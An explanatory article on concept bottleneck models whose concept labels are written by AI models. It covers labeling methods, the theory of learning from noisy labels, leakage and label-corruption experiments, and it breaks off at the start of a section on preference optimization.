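# Interpretable models trained on AI-written concept labels, and whose concepts they learn

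## How AI models came to write the labels for interpretable models

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first scores an input on a fixed list of named properties, such as "black wings" or "bone spur", and then computes its answer from those scores alone. The properties are called concepts, and the list is the vocabulary. Because the answer depends only on the scores, a person can read them to see what it is based on, which is hard to do with an ordinary classifier. To train the network, someone has to label which concepts are present in each example. The person or AI model that does this is the labeler, and the model that learns from the labels is the student. People used to do the labeling, but since about 2022 researchers have increasingly used other AI models, which often choose the vocabulary as well.

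### The bottleneck and its two losses

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and its standard form. They tried it on knee X-rays, where the task is to grade arthritis, and on CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Take a CUB photograph of a crow. The first part of the network, $g$, turns the pixels $x$ into 112 numbers, one per concept: ideally a high number for black wings, a low one for a red belly, and so on through beak shapes and back patterns. The second part, $f$, receives only those 112 numbers and turns them into scores for the 200 species. The prediction is

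$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}), \qquad \hat{c} = g(x).$$

Training needs three things for every photograph: the image $x$, the true species $y$, and a list $c$ of 112 zeros and ones that records which concepts are present. The concept loss adds up the errors on the concepts, and the task loss adds up the errors on the species:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{112} \ell\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_Y = \sum_i \ell\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

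Here $i$ runs over photographs, $j$ over concepts, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a single wrong prediction. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using the two losses. An independent model learns $g$ from the photographs and, separately, $f$ from the true concept labels. A sequential model learns $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the outputs of $g$. A joint model learns both at once by minimizing $\mathcal{L}_Y + \lambda \mathcal{L}_C$, where $\lambda$ weights concept errors relative to species errors. If $\lambda$ is small, training can make a concept differ from its label when that helps to identify the species.

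On CUB the joint model got 19.9% of the test birds wrong and the sequential model 24.3%, against 17.5% for a standard network that ignored the concepts. Concept accuracy, the share of predicted concepts that match the reference labels, was about 97% in each version of the bottleneck. (Task accuracy is the corresponding share for the final answer.)

The concept labels appear in the two formulas only as $c_j^{(i)}$ in the concept loss. The network receives "black wings" as a column of zeros and ones, and neither formula represents what the phrase means to a birdwatcher. If a different labeler fills in the column, the network learns from different labels under the same name.

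Besides making the explanation readable, the concepts let a person intervene by correcting a predicted concept, after which $f$ recomputes the answer. Suppose glare on the crow's feathers raises the score for grey wings and lowers the score for black wings. A birdwatcher who sees this can fix the wing color without knowing the species. Several of the 112 concepts describe the same property, so Koh and colleagues corrected them as a group, raising the score of the true color to the 95th percentile of its training values and lowering the others to the 5th. On the X-rays, correcting just two concepts cut the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. These corrections came from stored labels rather than from radiologists, so the figures probably overstate the benefit in practice. In a joint X-ray model with $\lambda = 0.01$, the predicted concepts were so far from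 their labels that substituting the true values made the grades slightly worse.

### Why expert labels are scarce

CUB originally came with 312 yes-or-no attributes for every photograph, or about 3.7 million labels in total. Each label came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. For some species, some workers chose a red belly and others chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with this noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labeled "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

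The cleaned labels therefore describe each species, and describe individual photographs only indirectly. In training, a crow whose belly is hidden behind a branch is still labeled with a belly color, and males, females and juveniles of a species share one description. Researchers usually call human-written reference labels "expert labels", including labels like these, despite their errors.

Labels are scarcer when the task requires experts. Radiologists graded the knee X-rays, but for most concepts only one radiologist read each image. Except for joint space narrowing, the study assessed the 18 clinical concepts only in participants who had reached the threshold for arthritis in at least one knee, and the dataset's users filled in zeros for everyone else. Eight of the 18 concepts were then dropped because almost no X-ray showed them. This was a large, well-organized medical study. Debole,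 Passerini and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that most applications have nothing comparable. Every concept added to the vocabulary later also requires another round of labeling.

Labeling concepts by hand is impractical for large datasets. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a bottleneck with 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, a general collection of more than a million photographs. Checking each photograph for each concept by hand would take over four billion judgments.

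### Three jobs an AI can take over

People used to choose the vocabulary, label each example, and judge whether the labels were any good. An AI can do any one of these tasks without doing the others. Debole and colleagues, for instance, kept a human vocabulary in their experiments and left only the labeling to AI. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) also treats vocabulary and labeling as separate steps, and uses an AI-written vocabulary only when nobody has supplied one.

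Researchers usually choose the vocabulary by asking a language model about each class in turn. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognizing a class, the things most often seen around it, and its broader categories. They ran every prompt twice and pooled the results. They then filtered out concepts longer than 30 characters, concepts too close to a class name (a "crow" concept would not explain a prediction of "crow"), near-duplicates, and concepts that the AI model used for labeling barely detected. Because of that last filter, the vocabulary depends partly on the labeling model, so choosing concepts and labeling them are less separate in practice than in principle.

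Recent papers still follow this recipe. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reuses two of the prompts and much of the filtering with GPT-4, and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes six language-model calls per class and applies similar filters. Interpretable language models need far longer concept lists. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a vocabulary of over 33,000 AI-written concepts.

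Judging is the most recent of the three tasks to pass from people to AI models. An LLM judge is a language model that scores the quality of labels or concept names. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the judge is Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which receives a passage and some candidate concepts and rates from 1 to 5 how strongly each concept is present. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) uses a council of five models that can process both images and text to score the explanations that bottlenecks give for their answers. People first compared explanations in pairs, three people to a pair, over 900 pairs. Where people clearly preferred one explanation, the council's scores matched 70.7% of their preferences, compared with 50% for random ranking. People were unanimous on only 31.4% of the pairs, and on those the council matched 83%. The council therefore agrees fairly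 well with human opinion, but people were judging which explanation was more useful, and an explanation can look useful even when it rests on wrong labels.

### How the labels come about in practice

**Image-text similarity.** Label-free CBM, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, takes its labels from CLIP, a vision-language model, meaning a model that relates images and text. CLIP has one encoder for images, $E_I$, and one for text, $E_T$. Both produce vectors in the same space, and the dot product of two vectors is large when the text fits the image. For every training image $x_i$ and concept $t_j$ the method computes

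$$P_{ij} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j).$$

Each of these numbers is a degree of fit, not a yes or a no. Training then adjusts the student's $j$-th concept until its scores rise and fall across the images in step with column $j$ of $P$, with extra weight on the images that score highest. The method drops any concept whose match with CLIP's column stays below 0.45 on held-out images, "to make sure our concepts are truthful". But the threshold measures agreement with CLIP, so a concept that CLIP gets wrong still passes if the student copies it well. On CUB, the method reached 74.3% task accuracy using 211 concepts of its own and none of the human concept labels, compared with 76.7% for a standard network.

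The same approach can be used on specialist images if a model trained on that kind of image exists. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), GPT-4o proposes concepts for chest X-rays that have no concept labels. A version of CLIP trained on medical images then scores the concepts, and clustering splits the scores into present and absent.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes LaBo, a system that also relies on CLIP but trains no concept predictor. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a smaller language model cuts them into short phrases, and a selection step keeps up to 50 phrases per class that are varied and typical of few classes. CLIP's dot product between image and phrase serves as the concept score, and training changes only the final layer. Because CLIP remains in the finished model as the labeler, its errors about a phrase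 carry into every explanation that uses the phrase. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, noting that if a concept called "usually round" ranks both circles and stripes highly, its name does not describe the computation.

**Detection with bounding boxes.** Similarity scores let through concepts that no photograph can show. In *VLG-CBM*, for example, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) found "loud music" in a Label-free CBM vocabulary. They instead used Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a written phrase, draws a box around the matching part of the image and gives the box a confidence score. A concept is labelled 1 for an image if it has a box above a confidence threshold, and 0 otherwise. Concepts with no such box in any image are removed from the vocabulary. This improves on similarity scores by tying labels to a place in the image.

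The detector, however, looks only for the concepts that the language model listed for the image's own class. In an image of a crow, any concept missing from the crow list gets a 0 without being checked. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces leakage to this step. Leakage is information in a concept's score that helps predict the answer but isn't part of the concept's meaning. The majority vote on CUB's human labels had a similar side effect, because there too the species determined the labels.

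**Yes-or-no questions.** The most direct method is to show an AI the example and ask whether the concept is present. Debole and colleagues include this method as a baseline, using the vision-language model LLaVA. The obstacle is the number of calls, since each pairing of example and concept needs its own. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculate that labeling the 560,000 texts in DBpedia for 476 concepts would take about 267 million calls. They also note that an earlier system used GPT-4 to label only 250 texts per dataset.

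De Santis and colleagues also label images by asking a model questions, but they ask fewer. They extract candidate concepts from the inner workings of an ordinary trained classifier. GPT-4.1 names each concept from example images, then marks it as present or absent in grids of 25 photographs, for up to 1,000 photographs per concept. Using grids costs much less than asking about each image separately, but the answers are slightly less accurate. The concept loss skips the remaining image-concept pairs because they are unlabeled, whereas the detector method treats concepts nobody asked about as absent.

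Sun and colleagues label texts by sentence similarity instead of asking a model questions about them. ChatGPT writes a list of concepts for each class. A sentence-embedding model, which maps sentences to vectors by meaning, then scores every text against every concept by the dot product of their vectors. This took about 1.6 hours for the largest datasets, whereas labeling 1,000 texts from each dataset with the language model Llama3-8B took 8.8 hours.

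A further step, called Automatic Concept Correction, sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept comes from another class's list. A sports story about a club's debts therefore scores zero on every concept from the business list, whatever the text contains. Task accuracy rose by about 3.5 percentage points on average, but this is weak evidence that the labels got better, because labels that carry the correct answer tend to raise accuracy whether or not they describe the text. Human ratings are more direct evidence. Crowdworkers rated how well the concepts matched the texts that most activated them, giving an average of 4.12 out of 5, against 2.75 for a rival that learned from Llama3-8B's labels, though the rival had only 1,000 labeled texts per dataset to learn from.

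### What the student's words mean

Debole and colleagues illustrate the danger with photographs of celebrities. A student model may wrongly detect a necktie and still use its "necktie" score to sort men from women, getting the final answer right and the explanation wrong. With an AI labeler, there are at least three judgments to compare, those of a person looking at the photograph, the labeler and the student. They will agree on most photographs, so only the disagreements are informative. If the person and the labeler disagree, say over a scarf, the student's score shows whose usage it has learned. If those two agree but the student differs, its "necktie" score follows some third pattern, perhaps anything associated with being male.

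Even a model trained on human labels can fail to learn the intended concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues examined bottleneck models with concepts that experts had specified in advance, and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. AI-written labels add a second problem, because a model can learn them perfectly and still end up with the labeler's concept instead of the human one. A high "necktie" score could therefore reflect what a person means by the word, what the labeler means by it, or something else.

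## What theory says a student learns from its labeler

The concept loss in a bottleneck compares the student's scores with a column of labels, and a short calculation shows which scores minimize it.

### The minimum of the concept loss

For a concept such as "striped wing", the student gives each photograph $x$ a score $p$ between 0 and 1. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$ if the label is yes and $-\ln(1-p)$ if the label is no. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A score of 0.99 gets a penalty of about 0.01 if the label is yes and 4.6 if it is no.

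Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the labeler says yes to this photograph. The average penalty and its slope are

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope is negative while $p$ is below $q$ and positive above it, so the penalty has a single minimum, at $p = q(x)$. If the labeler outputs yes seven times in ten, the average penalty is 0.61 for a score of 0.7, 0.69 for 0.5, and 0.76 for 0.9.

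Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Squared error is proper too, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes. A proof in *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) covers any number of classes, provided the student is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. These are the probabilities of the labels in the training data, so with an AI labeler, the ideal score is the probability that the labeler marks the wing as striped, which may differ from the probability that the wing has stripes.

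The student has to score photographs it has never seen, so the relevant probability is the share of yes answers among photographs it cannot distinguish. This probability is meaningful even though an AI labeler answers only once per photograph and would often repeat the same answer. An error is random for the student if it is unrelated to anything the student can detect in the input, so even a labeler that never changes its answers can make random errors.

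### Random error averages out, systematic error does not

Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that the concept is present, $m(x)$ for the probability that the labeler misses it when it is present, and $a(x)$ for the probability of a false alarm when it is absent. The analysis by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, rests on the identity

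$$q(x) = (1-m(x))\,\eta(x) + a(x)\,(1-\eta(x)).$$

Suppose a wing clearly has stripes, so $\eta = 1$, and the labeler gets 10% of such photographs wrong. The student's score approaches 0.9. Counting scores above 0.5 as a yes then gives the right answer for every one of these photographs, despite the wrong labels. A plain wing scores 0.1, which is correctly counted as a no.

Now suppose the labeler gets 90% of backlit birds wrong. A striped wing in such a photograph scores 0.1 and a plain wing 0.9, so the student is wrong every time, whereas the labeler was right one time in ten. Because of the cutoff, the student always gives the labeler's most common answer. It therefore never makes an error that the labeler makes less than half the time, but always makes one that the labeler makes more often than that.

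Three labelers with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different students:

| Where the labeler errs | Labeler accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 26% of photographs, whatever they show | 74% | 100% |
| 10% of ordinary photographs and 90% of backlit ones, which make up a fifth of the total | 74% | 80% |
| No photographs of perched birds, but 52% of those of birds in flight, which make up half | 74% | 50% |

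These figures assume an ideal student, a cutoff of 0.5 and a concept that is clearly present or absent. In the second row, the student is more accurate than its labeler overall but wrong about every backlit bird.

Menon and colleagues prove that the best classifier for the labels is also the best classifier for the truth under two conditions. The labeler's error rate may vary from input to input, but it must always be below one half, and it must be the same whether the concept is present or absent. The result holds only for a cutoff of 0.5. A radiologist might instead want to flag every X-ray with more than a 20% chance of a bone spur. If the labeler errs 20% of the time in both directions, the equivalent cutoff on the student's score is 32%, and it changes with the error rate.

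Labelers often miss concepts more readily than they invent them. One that misses 60% of striped wings and raises false alarms on 5% of plain ones leads to scores of 0.40 and 0.05. A cutoff at 0.5 would find no stripes at all, although a cutoff at 0.2 would separate the wings perfectly. Someone who knows the two error rates can recover the truth by solving the identity for $\eta$:

$$\eta(x) = \frac{q(x) - a(x)}{1 - m(x) - a(x)}.$$

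The labels alone are not enough to determine those rates. If $m$ and $a$ add up to 1, the labeler says yes equally often with and without the concept, so the concept cannot be recovered from its labels.

### Too little data or capacity

All of this assumes unlimited labels and a student that can represent any pattern in them. Real students have limited labels and can't represent every pattern, so they are less accurate than the best possible classifier, and label errors widen the gap. Menon and colleagues show that the gap measured against the truth is at most $1/(1-2\rho)$ times the gap measured against the labels, where $\rho$ is the labeler's highest error rate on any input. If a student agrees with the labels one percentage point less often than the best possible classifier, its gap against the truth could be up to 1.25 points when $\rho$ is 10%, 5 points when it is 40% and 50 points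 when it is 49%. A network trained on too few examples may also memorize individual labels, including random errors, instead of averaging over them.

Even random label errors can harm a model with limited capacity. According to Menon and colleagues, Long and Servedio showed in 2008 that a linear classifier trained with a standard loss can end up little better than guessing when labels flip at random. This matters for interpretable models because some fit only a simple classifier on top of frozen features.

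Limited capacity can also help by making a student more accurate than its labeler. In the second row of the table, if the student cannot recognize backlighting, it can only distinguish striped wings, 74% of which the labeler marks yes, from plain wings, 26% of which the labeler marks yes. With a cutoff at 0.5, it classifies all of them correctly, including the backlit ones. Given more capacity or more examples, the same student would learn to recognize backlighting and copy the labeler's mistake. This suggests caution about the main attraction of AI labels, their low cost, because more labels from the same labeler reduce random error but make the student copy the systematic error more exactly.

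An imperfect student usually still has some form of calibration, meaning that about 80% of the photographs it scores near 0.8 are labeled yes. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that this holds approximately even if the student cannot represent the true probabilities, provided that no smooth adjustment of its finished scores would reduce the loss much. That condition is plausible for well-trained networks. The calibration is again to the labels, so it does not show that the student or its labeler can recognize stripes.

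### Rare concepts

When the vocabulary is long, most concepts are absent from most inputs, so even a small false-alarm rate can make many of the positive labels wrong. If 1,000 of 100,000 texts contain a legal argument, a labeler that catches 90% of them finds 900. If it also mislabels 1% of the other 99,000 texts, it adds 990 false alarms. Only 900 of its 1,890 positive labels, or about 48%, are then correct.

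This labeler is correct on 98.9% of all texts, slightly less than the 99% it would get right by answering no every time. The share of its positive labels that are correct depends heavily on how common the concept is. With the same two rates, that share would be about 91% for a concept present in 10% of texts, but only 8% for a concept present in 0.1%.

Whether the false alarms harm the student depends on where they fall. If they are scattered at random, an ideal student gives texts with a legal argument a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.01, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it makes no mistakes. But if all 990 false alarms fall among 1,000 news reports about trials, the labeler marks 99% of those reports as containing a legal argument, and an ideal student marks all of them. Half of the texts the student marks are then trial reports, so it has learned the concept "legal argument or trial report". The figure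 of 48% is the same in both cases, so someone auditing these labels would need to read the false alarms as well as count them.

### How leakage works

So far the student has learned only from concept labels. A bottleneck is also trained to predict the final answer, and when the concepts do not fully determine that answer, training favors putting extra information into the concept scores. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a low concept loss ensures that a score contains its concept but does not keep other information out. In principle, one score could encode the entire input.

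In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give an example with three independent concepts, each present half the time. The answer is yes if at least two are present, but the bottleneck has labels for only the first two. If both are present the answer is yes, and if both are absent it is no. In the remaining half of cases, exactly one of them is present and the answer depends on the third concept, so a model that knows only the first two can do no better than chance.

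Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random yes case gets a higher score than a random no case. A network given the true labels of the two concepts reached 0.875, exactly the value expected from the coin tosses. The jointly trained bottleneck, with the same two concepts and no label for the third, reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score that carried information only about its own concept would give 0.5.

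A score can carry information about a missing concept because it is a number, while the label is only a yes or a no. Suppose the student gives a present concept 0.99 when the missing concept is also present, and 0.95 when it is not. Both scores are far above 0.5, so concept accuracy stays perfect. The lower score adds 0.04 to the concept loss, but using the missing concept to resolve a 50/50 prediction can reduce the task loss by up to 0.69. If the final layer can magnify the difference between 0.95 and 0.99, the student lowers its total loss this way unless the concept loss has a very large weight.

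One formal measure, from *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), fits this case well:

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c}, c).$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits, $c$ denotes the true concepts and $\hat{c}$ the student's scores. Leakage is how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the answer once the true concepts are known. In the three-concept example, the true concepts leave the answer at even odds in half the cases, so the remaining uncertainty averages half a bit per case. An AUC of 0.999 suggests that the scores remove nearly all of it.

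Mahinpei and colleagues found that concept scores still leak information when the concepts are trained before the final layer, even though this order would ideally remove the incentive to leak. They took handwritten digits without any fours or fives, trained a network on the concepts "is a four" and "is a five", and then trained a second network to tell odd from even using only those two scores. Every concept label was "no", so the labels were useless for the task. The second network still reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores reflected how much each digit looked like a four or a five, which is related to which digit it was.

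Concept accuracy cannot detect any of this. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two bottlenecks trained on synthetic images of 3D shapes, both with perfect concept and task accuracy. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, which should not hurt a model that uses the concepts as named. One model matched a final layer trained on the true concepts, but the other, trained with a tenth as much weight on the concept loss, fell 67 percentage points below it.

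Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 prevents most of the leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with rounded concepts as free of leakage by definition, while *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes leakage as weaker but still present with yes-or-no concepts. The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish between comparing predictions with the labels and comparing them with the concepts themselves. A rounded prediction that always matches its label adds no information to the label, but an AI-written label may already contain more than the concept. For example, if the labeler wrongly marks "striped wing" mostly on hawks, the label carries information about hawks, and so will the predictions of a student that copies it perfectly.

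Unrounded scores can pick up such information even from a labeler whose most common answer is always right. Suppose the labeler recognizes striped wings on 95% of flying birds that have them and 70% of perched ones. An ideal student gives the two groups scores of 0.95 and 0.70, so its "striped wing" score also indicates the bird's pose, and the final layer can use that information.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage must therefore give up accuracy. In its example, a leak-free bird classifier with only 22 labeled concepts identified 47.6% of the birds. Espinosa Zarlenga then added 500 unlabeled scores to the bottleneck and a penalty for wrong answers when all 22 concepts have their true values. Task accuracy rose to 73.3%,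 concept predictions were almost as good as before, and the model still responded properly to corrections. For a typical species, about four of the five most heavily weighted inputs were the same in both models.

This is good evidence that a model can use extra information without distorting the named concepts, if that information is kept separate. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is still incomplete, because nobody knows what the 500 extra scores mean. His remedy also requires true concept values for training. If those values come from an AI labeler, the penalty teaches the model to respond properly to the labeler's corrections.

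### When a learned concept matches a human one

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) use a thought experiment to define when a model's score matches a person's concept. The person has a knob for each of their own concepts and watches the model's scores while turning the knobs. They can safely name a score after a knob if turning the other knobs doesn't change the score while that knob stays fixed. Turning that knob up must also, on average, always move the score in the same direction. Marconato and colleagues call this alignment, and prove that aligned scores do not leak.

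For an ideal student, the first condition separates the two kinds of label error. If the labeler errs on 10% of all photographs, the student scores striped wings 0.9 and plain wings 0.1 in any lighting, so its score is aligned despite the wrong labels. With the labeler that fails on backlit birds, the score of a striped wing drops from 0.9 to 0.1 when only the lighting changes, which violates the first condition. This score still meets the second condition, because striped wings score higher than plain ones on average over all photographs.

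The definition also makes alignment depend on the person. "Intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor's explanation and meaningless to a patient. Marconato and colleagues mention that labels from language models can save effort, but warn that they may leave out necessary concepts or mix several meanings of a word, and "cannot guarantee alignment to a specific human observer". They accept imperfect alignment because people communicate well enough with slightly different meanings, and only concepts that appear in explanations need to match.

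A different account starts from models that have no concept labels. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, consider a model that sees two handwritten digits and must decide whether their sum is odd. The intended concepts are the digits, but a model can answer perfectly without learning them if it sorts each digit into odd or even. Bortolotti and colleagues call such a solution a shortcut. With digits from 0 to 4 and a fixed rule for getting from concepts to the answer, there are 64 shortcuts. If the model also learns that rule, as a bottleneck does, there are about 100,000.

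They prove that if no all-or-nothing shortcut fits the data, any model with the best possible fit must have the intended concepts and final rule, up to reordering and renaming. The proof assumes that each input determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that spreading probability over different sets of concepts doesn't improve the final layer's predictions. An incomplete vocabulary breaks the second assumption and also causes leakage.

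Labeling all the true concepts is the most reliable way to exclude wrong ones, but the model can still learn the wrong final rule. Bortolotti and colleagues showed this by leaving every pair in which an even digit comes before an odd one out of training, then testing on those pairs. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Without concept labels, F1 was 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 on the new kind. Full concept labels raised F1 on the new kind only to 0.40. It reached 0.97 when the final layer also learned directly from the true concepts.

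When the labeler is an AI, the important word in this result is "true". If the AI consistently counts trial reports as legal arguments, complete labels rule out every other concept of a legal argument, including the human one.

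## Experiments that corrupt concept labels on purpose

To measure how much label error a model can tolerate, researchers take a dataset with trusted labels, corrupt a known share of them and train on the result. Random errors would not affect an ideal model with unlimited data as long as most labels were right, but real models have far less data.

### Flipping labels at random

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran the most thorough of these tests. They used CUB and AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2), which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts. They reversed each yes-or-no concept label with the same probability, independently of the others. Their main experiments used independent models, so the final layer also learned from corrupted labels.

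On CUB, task accuracy was 74.3% with clean concept labels, 57.7% with 10% of them flipped, 50.4% with 20% and 4.0% with 40%. Concept accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 85.4% over the same range. On AwA2, task accuracy fell less at 20% noise, from 86.5% to 82.3%, but dropped to 41.9% at 40%. Corrupting the species labels did little harm by comparison, and corrupting both kinds of label was hardly worse than corrupting the concept labels alone.

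In principle, the labels still contained most of the information. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, and a majority vote over 30 labels that are each wrong 20% of the time is right more than 99.9% of the time. The student still got 8.4% of concepts wrong at that noise level, compared with 3.5% on clean labels, probably because it memorized some of the errors.

### Why a small loss in concepts becomes a large loss in answers

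A concept accuracy of 85.4% means that about 16 of the 112 concepts are wrong per photograph, up from about four. It is also not far above the 75% that a student could get by predicting "no" for every concept. The concepts fall into 28 groups, such as wing color, and if a bird has one property from each group, "no" is correct for the other 84 concepts.

Even very small error rates add up when an answer depends on many concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, show this with a model that checks completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid only if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are, so a single wrong concept is enough to reject a valid board. If each concept is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the rest, the chance of rejecting a valid board is

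$$1-(1-\epsilon)^{27}.$$

That is 24% when $\epsilon$ is 1% and 56% when it is 3%. Mistakes matter less for birds, because the final layer weights the evidence and can tolerate some of them.

The damage on CUB was also very uneven. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average drop, and about 23% of concepts were susceptible. Some concepts will always fall by more than the average, so the size of the gap is more informative than this percentage. At 40% noise, accuracy was 98.6% on the other concepts and 39.6% on the susceptible ones, which is worse than tossing a coin. Mostly the same concepts were susceptible when Park and colleagues repeated the flipping with different random seeds.

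They suspect that ambiguous and rare concepts suffer most. Arithmetic supports this for rare concepts. If a concept is present in 5% of photographs and 40% of its labels are flipped, 41% of photographs are labeled as having it, and only 7% of those really do. A student that can find no pattern in such labels may do best by answering no. This would also explain why the susceptible share is so close to a quarter, the fraction of concepts that a bird typically has. The student may be missing those concepts while correctly answering no for the rest.

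Those properties identify the bird. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the clean model's final layer were all susceptible. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" was among the most important concepts in the clean model, but at 40% noise it had almost no weight.

Correcting the concepts by hand cannot fully repair the damage from noisy labels. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model trained on clean labels identified 99.8% of birds. Models trained with 20% and 30% noise still identified 95.7% and 89.4%, but the model trained with 40% noise identified only 53.1%, well below what the clean model achieved without corrections. Since full correction removes all of the concept predictor's mistakes, the remaining errors must come from the final layer, which had learned the wrong associations between concepts and species.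 Models trained on noisy labels were also more easily misled when a person made a mistake while correcting concepts.

The order of training matters too. Independent and sequential models have the same concept predictor and differ only in the final layer. The CUB results were:

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy, independent and sequential | Task accuracy, independent | Task accuracy, sequential | Concept accuracy, joint | Task accuracy, joint |
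|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 59.3% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

At 30% noise, sequential training doubles task accuracy without making the concept predictions more accurate. The final layer is trained on the concept predictor's actual outputs, so it can learn to compensate for consistent errors. At 40% noise, a jointly trained model still classifies half of the birds correctly, probably because of leakage, though only 57.3% of its concept predictions are right. Choosing among these models by task accuracy would mean choosing the jointly trained one, which has the least accurate explanations.

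Park and colleagues also report a concept alignment score. To compute it, they group photographs by the student's internal representation of a concept, then check how cleanly the groups separate photographs that have the concept from those that don't. On CUB, the score fell from 84.3% to 71.8% at 20% noise and 58.4% at 40%. This decline was steady, at about 6.5 points for every additional 10% of labels flipped, whereas task accuracy collapsed between 20% and 40%.

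### Sharpness-aware training and targeted correction

Park and colleagues tried two remedies, one during training and one afterwards. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights $w$ at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\varepsilon\|_2 \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(w+\varepsilon).$$

At each step the method moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This makes training less likely to settle on solutions that depend on a precise setting of the weights, as memorized labels often do. For a simplified two-layer network, Park and colleagues show that the method acts like a penalty on large internal activations and large final-layer weights.

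On CUB, sharpness-aware training raised task accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. Accuracy on susceptible concepts rose by about four points at both noise levels. But the method also raised task accuracy on clean labels, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so 20% noise still lowered task accuracy by about 25 points, compared with about 24 under ordinary training. On this dataset, the method improved the model in general without making it more resistant to noise. The results were more favorable on AwA2, where the loss at 20% noise shrank from 4.1 points to 2.0.

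The other remedy is to choose carefully which concepts a person corrects. The susceptible ones would be the best choice, but finding them requires a model trained on clean labels. Park and colleagues therefore rank concepts by the entropy of their scores,

$$H(\hat c) = -\hat c \ln \hat c - (1-\hat c)\ln(1-\hat c),$$

which is highest at 0.5, where the student is least sure. At 20% noise, correcting five randomly chosen concepts raised task accuracy from about 50% to 56%, while correcting the five most uncertain raised it to 71%. Ten such corrections gave 82%, or 85% in combination with sharpness-aware training. At 40% noise, ten corrections with both remedies reached only 12.4%.

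This works because random errors leave the student unsure, but it can fail when a labeler repeats an error, since the student may then learn the error with confidence. In the earlier example of a labeler that gets 90% of backlit birds wrong, an ideal student scores a striped wing 0.9 in ordinary light and 0.1 when backlit. Those two scores have the same entropy, so ranking by uncertainty would not prioritize the backlit photographs for human review.

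### Concept Preference Optimization

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changing the concept loss itself. They note that wrong labels are common, citing a finding that 12% of the animal images in ImageNet's validation set are mislabeled. Training can also introduce errors, since randomly cropping a photograph may cut off the beak that its label describes.

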